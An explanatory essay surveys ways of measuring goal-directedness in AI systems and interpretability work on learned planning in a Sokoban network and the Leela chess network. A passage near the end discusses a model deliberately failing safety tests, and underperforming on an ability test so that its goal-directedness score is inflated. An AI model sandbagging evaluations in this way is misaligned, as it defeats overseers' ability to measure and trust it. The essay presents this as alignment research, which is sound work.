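Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. With the *physical stance*, you calculate its movements from the laws of physics, as you might for a rock sliding down a slope. With the *design stance*, you expect it to do what its makers designed it to do, as most people do with a laptop. With the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, however it works inside.

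Treating a system as if it pursues a goal is most useful when its mechanism is hardest to follow. Few people could trace a chess program's calculations, but anyone who assumes that it "wants" to win can rule out most of its legal moves. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a stronger example, the policy network of AlphaGo, which can play go at a high level without looking ahead. Describing the network mechanically would mostly mean listing apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is six words long.

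Dennett also argued against asking whether such a system *really* has goals. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from the physics of their particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than we need to attribute them to a thermostat. If a workable physical description showed that the thermostat has no real goals, the Martians could conclude the same about us. Dennett accepted that the most useful stance depends on the observer's abilities, but he thought the patterns that stance picks out exist in the behaviour regardless of who is observing.

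### A goal for every policy

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is easy to find one that a given system maximises, so finding one doesn't show that the system pursues a goal. If every outcome is worth zero, no action is better than any other, so even a robot that tosses a coin at every junction behaves optimally. A robot that always turns left maximises a function that gives one point for each left turn, and a bottle cap maximises one that gives points for staying put.

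This doesn't refute Dennett, because he asked for useful predictions and neither trick supplies any. The all-zero function would fit anything the coin-tosser did, so it can't predict what the coin-tosser will do. The function that rewards left turns predicts the second robot perfectly, but only by restating the robot's policy. A behavioural test therefore needs a stricter criterion than fit, and researchers have proposed several.

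Orseau and colleagues make two kinds of description compete. A *device* responds to its inputs by a rule, while an *agent* acts to reach a goal. Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer saw. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible devices. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and took the shortest route to it, apart from some rate of mistakes.

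When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave its path a probability of about 1 in 82,000 and the device description about 1 in 77 million, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Triangles that ran in circles or simply turned when they met a wall were classified as devices.

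The result depends on which descriptions are compared. One triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. It was classified as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, after which the result overwhelmingly favoured an agent. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was given a 0.92 probability of being a device. This figure is misleading because both descriptions predicted its moves slightly worse than guessing at random among four moves would have, and the formula divides all the probability between the two descriptions however poorly they predict. Orseau and colleagues present their definition as relative to the observer, so they would probably not object to this.

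A thermostat is close to the borderline. "If the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room close to the setting", so neither description has much of an advantage.

### Swapping the heater and the cooler

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would be no use in a wider pipe. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If π(m) is the policy a system adopts when m describes the effects of its actions, then an agent has π(m) ≠ π(m′) for some m and m′. The effects must also be the reason for the change, so the system should stop responding if its actions no longer affect anything.

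In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice should try to go left.

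The same kind of experiment can show whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it cares about its position only because of the cheese.

Suppose someone swaps the wires on a thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler and is set to 20 degrees. At 18 degrees the thermostat calls for heat, but the cooler comes on. The thermostat keeps calling for heat, and the room gets colder until the cooler can do no more. If the room had started at 22 degrees, it would have kept getting hotter. The thermostat follows the same rule as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. The engineer who made it would rewire it, and would have wired it differently in the first place if the heater and cooler had been the other way round. Kenton and colleagues,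 who use the simpler case of a heater altered to cool, conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually stays fixed, so in general only the training process counts as an agent. They consider this an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This view resembles Garrabrant's suggestion that the agent-like part may lie in a system's history, and it has the same drawback for anyone who wants to know about the trained system alone. But some trained systems might pass the test by themselves. You could tell a language model that someone had swapped the controls and see whether it swapped its commands.

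A simple mechanism can pass the test. Suppose the engineer adds a rule to the thermostat that exchanges its two outputs if the room's temperature has been moving away from the setting for ten minutes. The thermostat would now recover from the swap without any search or any model of the room beyond a record of recent temperatures. Whether it has changed its *policy* depends on what you count as one trial. It has adapted if the ten minutes belong to an earlier trial, but if they belong to the same trial, it has followed one fixed rule throughout.

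### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They begin with a utility function and construct a family of imaginary agents that pursue it with different degrees of skill, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. They then find the member of the family that best predicts the real system, and measure how much better its predictions are than a blind guess. For the step-by-step problems they study, the score is

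MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here a is the action the real system takes in situation s, k is the number of actions available, and π_β is the imaginary agent with skill β. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over the real system's behaviour. When β is 0, the imaginary agent chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more reliably.

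Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary mouse that best predicts its behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of that prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a blind guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does the coin-tossing robot. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0 for cheese, even though its movements are perfectly predictable.

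To exclude goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let the utility function depend only on chosen outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the actions themselves. If actions counted, every deterministic policy could get the top score. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell you little.

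MEG gives a system that reliably defeats a goal the same score as one that reliably achieves it. If the swapped thermostat has to call for either heating or cooling at every step, it makes the worst possible choice each time, yet it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues anticipate such cases and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance, though for simplicity they don't do so themselves.

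The score is best understood as a measure of the evidence that a system pursues a goal. One experiment used policies that were optimal for reaching a goal area in a small grid world, and varied the size of the area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier, although the policies remained optimal. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, just as hitting a large target takes few bits of optimisation. The score stayed high when it was instead calculated for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to pursue a narrower goal than the real one.

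This also means a low score may show only that the observer measured the wrong outcome. Since the score covers only situations the system encounters, two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the grid.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system may miss a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities should allow:

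goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used everything it had, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model is asked to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another model that also averages 16 cm, but could not have done better, scores 1.

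To estimate the models' ability, Everitt and colleagues gave them each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they asked a model only to measure the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately. The other tasks were dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and a task that combined all of these. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

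Most models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They could measure each block as often as they liked. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.25 cm. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built poor towers without doing so.

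Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither built the two equal towers perfectly under disturbance, but both scored very high for goal-directedness on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly in a separate test, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan what to build.

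The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed below its estimated ability. Long conversations can also make models perform worse, so the team led the Gemini models through the parts of the job one at a time within a single conversation. They generally did better this way than when they managed the whole job themselves.

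All eight models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores. The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model also makes less than its full effort on the small task, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A low score also doesn't establish that a model lacks goals. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, so it could be putting brevity ahead of the tower.

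### Five kinds of patient

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well a system's past behaviour predicts what it will do under new conditions. They assume that the system has a world model, makes exactly correct predictions about familiar conditions, and always takes the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. These assumptions make the observer's task easier than it would be in practice.

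The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. A cures two types and B cures three, so the system prefers B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two of the five types already had that blood pressure, and A cures one of these while B cures both. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. With the second drug, A might therefore cure between one and four types, and B between two and five.

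| | Types cured by A | Types cured by B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the second drug** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| **With it, according to one possible world model** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| **With it, according to another** | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

Both world models fit everything that anyone has observed, so the doctors can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Behaviour is more informative when the new conditions resemble the old ones. Suppose nine of ten types of patient already had the blood pressure in question, and B cured seven of those nine while A cured three. The tenth type could add at most one cure to either total, so the system would certainly choose B. Observing a system in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something has changed, not how, an observer can't rule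 out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen.

Past behaviour gives less guidance if the observer is unsure of the goal. In the five-type example, the least favourable world model makes B worse than A by 0.4, or two types in five. If the system instead pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy, the guaranteed limit on B's disadvantage rises to 0.64. If nothing connects the system's notion of health to recovery, the limit is 1, the largest possible difference, so past behaviour gives no guidance. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent is in this situation, since it may be heading for doors or for anything red.

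### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because goals are too vague. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. You could test these possibilities by changing the cheese or the timing, but each result would leave further distinctions to test. Any goal has a slightly more specific version that would have produced all the behaviour you have observed so far. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon. If they also want to avoid injury, they still go on practice runs but lengthen them only gradually, so an observer who saw a single run might not be able to tell whether they had this second goal.

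Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are less of a problem. They point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. But MEG is zero for any goal that the mouse can't affect, which seems the right answer. They reply that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it just means that a mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese is poor evidence of whether it likes cheese.

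Adding a second mouse creates a more serious problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. The methods Rajcic and Søgaard consider for such cases need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI systems that interact with people and with one another face this problem most of the time.

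Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first trying to identify the systems' goals. They are open to the reply that the existing measures are useful rules of thumb even if their assumptions are false, provided researchers state the assumptions and use the measures where they fit.

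Dennett's followers could accept most of this, since he never claimed that a system has only one correct set of goals. Two researchers who agree on the possible goals and the outcomes to record should get the same score from the same behaviour. People can still dispute the choice of goals, but they can see what they disagree about.

Agreeing on the possible goals doesn't help if a system behaves well during a test for reasons of its own. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that a system with the wrong goals might act as its developers wish, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served those goals. This is one reason they combine behavioural tests with probes. Such behaviour could mislead an observer of the tower task. If the model that could have averaged 17 cm measured carelessly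 enough in the separate test to lower its estimated ability to 16 cm, its score would rise from 0.5 to 1.

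## Can training produce a planner that nobody programmed?

Tests of behaviour can mislead, so some researchers look inside networks instead. This is easier if they know what to look for, but in 2022 alignment researchers disagreed about whether training would tend to produce a search process.

### Does gradient descent favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect that training can produce a planner. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and training tends to produce simple solutions. A search process can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces, because it works out each action when it is needed instead of storing it. *Searching for Search* (2022) gives the example of a book of chess openings. A far shorter program could in theory find the same moves by looking ahead.

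Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that a short program can be very slow. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to come out in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for 10 different numbers, and about 2.4 billion billion for 20. People write short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. In gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, the network design fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training looks for the weights that give the best results within that limit. A network that uses computation to compare options has less left for recognising good ones directly. Vendrov therefore thought training might well be more likely to produce a collection of rules of thumb than a search.

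Vendrov used "search" to mean only what Demski calls selection, so the claim was narrower than its title. Training might still produce powerful controllers, and it might also produce search in environments like randomised mazes, which have so few regularities that there are no shortcuts to learn.

John Wentworth replied that checking possible actions one by one is only brute force, a very inefficient kind of search. He defined search as turning a goal into a plan, which doesn't require checking every action. Someone planning a holiday, for example, usually finds a free week before looking at flights, which rules out most holidays without considering any of them. This first step works for almost any destination, so it is useful for many goals. Search can also break a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. A route from London to Naples might combine a route from London to Paris with one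 from Paris to Naples, and the same general route finder can find both. Wentworth expected training to favour such reusable parts because they need fewer weights. The remaining weights can then take almost any value, which gives training more ways to reach a solution of this kind.

Vendrov doubted a similar argument from another commenter, saying that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a measure of size), and that these need not have short descriptions. He also thought Wentworth's definition stretched the word "search". People solving hard problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which Vendrov called "not very search-like", and some algorithms calculate the best answer without trying any. Much of this dispute is about terminology, but Wentworth also had a substantive point, because Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns general problem solving, which a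 network could do without listing candidates.

Network design also matters. Language models use a design called the transformer, which passes information through each layer once for every word or part of a word it produces. *Searching for Search* points out that this limits the number of consecutive steps, and that a transformer has to relearn a routine for every layer that uses it. A *recurrent* network runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can reuse what it has learned. The planner that researchers understand best is in a recurrent network trained on puzzles much like Vendrov's mazes. Both the design and the puzzles make this network a favourable place to look for search, so finding search there wouldn't refute Vendrov.

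### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

Each standard training level is a 10×10 board with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step. If it finishes in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target, it earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

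In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this game by *model-free* reinforcement learning. They gave the networks no component for predicting the next position and no search algorithm. Training only increased the probability of actions that led to more points.

Their best design, called DRC, has a memory shaped like the board. The network has three layers with 32 *channels* each, and each channel holds one number for every square. The layers update these numbers with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values on and around it. A kernel does the same calculation on every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

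Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, their network solved 99 per cent of test levels, while the designs they tested with built-in planning machinery solved at most 84 per cent. Its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on boards with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. When they made it wait before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain at 4.7 per cent for six steps of waiting.

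The benefit from waiting is the most suggestive of these results. The board doesn't change while the network waits, so a fixed reaction to the board wouldn't improve. Something in the memory must be getting better, but the test can't show what it is.

### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the agent's memory. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

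They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next be pushed off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. The simplest probes each received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. They were far more accurate than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own future moves. The predictions for a whole board usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These predictions became more accurate while the network waited, and sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

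To test whether the network used these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added numbers to the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random numbers of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively.

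Taufeeque and colleagues had meanwhile found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, though every step lowers its score. Its plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at other times. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles, so most of them seem to be a way of gaining time to compute. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a similar theoretical account of thinking, as a strategy for changing an agent's internal state so that it chooses better actions later.

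In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded with "low confidence" that the network did not search in this sense. They found no number in its memory that scored a whole plan, and the waiting time a level needed did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on that level.

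### How the network builds a path

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the network's weights to work out much of its planning method. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. They called 59 channels *path channels* because together these hold the planned routes of the boxes and the player.

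The first step is to start paths at both ends. Some kernels detect boxes and targets on the board and put high numbers in the path channels next to them. Other kernels then extend the paths. If a box is going to be pushed right from one square, it will arrive on the next square to the right, so the forward kernel copies the "right" signal there. The backward kernel copies it the other way, to the square the box must have come from. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a clear corridor and the target is on square 6. In an idealised version, the "box right" channel fills in like this:

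| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | → | | | | → | |
| **After one extension** | → | → | | → | → | |
| **After two** | → | → | → | → | → | |

Other kernels turn a path by passing the signal from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

The network also stops paths at walls and other obstacles by putting negative numbers in the path channels there. These numbers cancel the signal that would otherwise spread into the obstacles. The extension kernels carry negative numbers as well as positive ones, so a path that hits a wall gets erased from the wall backwards. In one 20×20 level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and met a wall. The negative signal travelled back and weakened the path at the junction. The network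 then extended the other branch, which joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative numbers near that wall positive, the network tried to plan a route through it.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test at places in 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly faded beside a negative number. Making that number positive kept the path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9 per cent of cases in the channels for nearer moves. They explain the lower figure by the other uses negative numbers have in the nearer-move channels, including competition between paths.

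When a box has two workable routes, the network's short-term channels compete to select one. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a slight lead grows until only one direction is left. When the connecting weights between two directions were set to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so the network can store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

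The network then copies the box's route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. A few more channels select the next move.

### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should make the network solve far fewer levels. The researchers set the stored values of chosen channels to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 path channels picked at random, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

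The other 37 channels also matter. They include the ones that pick out the next move, and changing those altered the player's action in about 99 per cent of cases. But the network can work out their contents afresh at each step, whereas it needs time to rebuild a long plan. The comparison therefore shows where the network stores its plans, but is weaker evidence about which channels it could do without.

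Changing the box-movement channels altered the network's action in 86.3 per cent of cases, on a generous test that counts a success if the researchers can get the network to take any alternative action. The probes from 2024 scored 82.5 per cent on the same kind of test, but only 49.3 per cent when each alternative direction was counted separately. Some failures occurred because the network avoided pushes that would trap a box. The player-movement channels scored 53.2 per cent, partly because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

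A good explanation should also tell you how to fix the network when it fails. On much larger boards, the numbers in the path channels faded before the two ends of a long path could meet. If a path kept 90 per cent of its strength at each square, for example, it would have 35 per cent left after 10 squares but only 1.5 per cent after 40. So the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory, which include the extension kernels, by a constant. A network trained only on 10×10 boards then solved a 40×40 level that had defeated it before. (They had also replaced its final component, which accepts only the original board size, with a small probe.)

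Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the constant as 1.4 in the main text, but the appendix gives 1.2 for the successful run and shows a network scaled by 1.4 going round in a loop on a 40×40 board. The correct value is probably 1.2. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that the explanation leaves out something that matters on large boards.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition, so the method isn't specific to one training run. In the main network, the weights behind the competition formed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. But all five networks have a memory laid out like the board, and a design without that advantage might learn something else. Bush and colleagues found evidence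 of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The researchers also couldn't interpret 21 of the Sokoban network's channels, and they don't know what makes it switch from one box to another. Moving the player one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

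### Is it selection?

The Sokoban network does at least part of what Demski means by selection. It represents alternative paths explicitly, extends several at once and keeps one. It differs from simulated annealing, his model case, in which an option's score doesn't depend on the other options. The network's paths interfere with one another while they are still incomplete, and the one that gets ahead suppresses the other.

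The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it compares the lengths of finished routes. In one experiment, a box had two routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When the researchers wrote both into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the long route was three squares short and the short route two, it chose the short one. The network also has other biases, such as a slight preference for some directions over others.

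Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless think the path channels resemble a *value function*, which estimates how good each action is in a given position. Positive numbers spread along a path from targets and negative ones from obstacles, and the network follows the stronger path. This is a kind of evaluation, but it applies to individual pushes, which could explain why the 2024 study found no score for a whole plan.

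The Sokoban network is closer to the maze program that numbers the squares outwards from the exit, though it adds pruning and competition. That kind of program counts as search in Wentworth's broad sense, but the network doesn't have the neat division into parts that he hoped for. Its forward kernel contains a fact about the game, that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and also extends the plan. So the network has part of a world model, but you couldn't remove it and leave the search intact, much as in Flint's program, which models and plans in one loop.

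It is harder to say whether the network represents an objective. Several channels mark where the targets are, and if you move a target, the network plans a route to the new place. But nothing in the memory encodes the rule that boxes belong on targets. That rule comes from the kernels that start paths at target squares, so you couldn't get the same network to line the boxes up against a wall by changing its input. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an optimiser to represent its objective explicitly, and a strict reader could say that this network doesn't.

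Taufeeque and colleagues take the less strict view and present the network as the first clear example of an agent that is a mesa-optimiser. On that reading, its objective already differs from the one it was trained on. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so the 13-square route scores 0.6 points less than the 7-square route, but the values in the path channels don't reflect length. This does little harm on ordinary levels, because the shorter path usually connects first.

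## If a network works out the right move, does it play it?

The Sokoban network had no search to copy, because its training only rewarded it for solving levels. Many chess networks, however, learn from the output of a search program, so a network that plays as if it plans could be reproducing the search's results without searching. Researchers looking for planning inside one of the strongest chess networks found good evidence that it looks ahead. They also found thousands of puzzles in which the winning move ranks first partway through the network's layers, but the network plays a different move.

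### Learning from a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, combines a neural network with an outside search program. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program explores possible continuations and runs the network on each new position it reaches. To decide which move to explore next, it uses a scoring rule that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out:

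score = average value so far + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is how many times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c controls how much the second part counts. The search explores a move early when the network favours it, but if the resulting positions turn out badly, the move's average value falls and the search shifts to other moves. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

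The visits are also the network's training target. If the search visits one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times, training adjusts the network to give them probabilities of 75, 19 and 6 per cent. The network could get close to these figures by doing something like a search in its own layers, or by learning which kinds of move the search usually visits most. For example, a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once is often good, and a network could recognise the pattern without working out what happens next.

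The network plays well without the outside search, but much better with it. In a tournament reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), Leela was rated 2,858 when it searched for 400 steps per move and 2,292 when it played the network's top choice without searching. By the usual formula for chess ratings, the weaker version should score about 4 per cent of the points against the stronger one.

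Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much of a search they could compress into a network of their own. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained networks to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

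The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have been looking up stored answers. The program compares only the moves available in the current position. We can't tell from its strength whether the network looks further ahead to produce each estimate.

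The copy has an odd weakness in completely won positions. Stockfish's estimate is 100 per cent for every forced checkmate, whether it takes three moves or thirty, and the network has no record of its own earlier moves. It can therefore start on one winning plan, switch to another, and occasionally draw or even lose. The training data don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, which is enough to explain the weakness, so it needn't mean that the network can't plan.

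### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with the outside search switched off. This version had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model. It is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

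The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

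The first of their three methods was an intervention called *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela's network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

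Their second method traced how the information travels. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, components that copy information between squares, and each head has 4,096 weights that set how much passes between each pair of squares. A head called L12H12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the ways particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

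Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This was easier than it would be in an ordinary game, because each puzzle had one clearly best line and the network had already solved it.

Together, the results from the three methods are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in sharp tactical positions. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each position, so they could not tell whether the network compares that line with others. They don't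 have a full description of the algorithm either.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested how far ahead the same network looks and whether it considers more than one line. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, using about 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest lines. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move they were only slightly useful, though still better than probes on a random network.

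L12H12 carries information back most strongly when one player moves to a square, the other captures there, and the first player then moves somewhere else. This holds whether the pattern covers moves one to three or moves three to five. The head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't. A look-ahead algorithm would reuse a mechanism at different depths like this. But a general algorithm shouldn't depend so heavily on which squares the pieces land on, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

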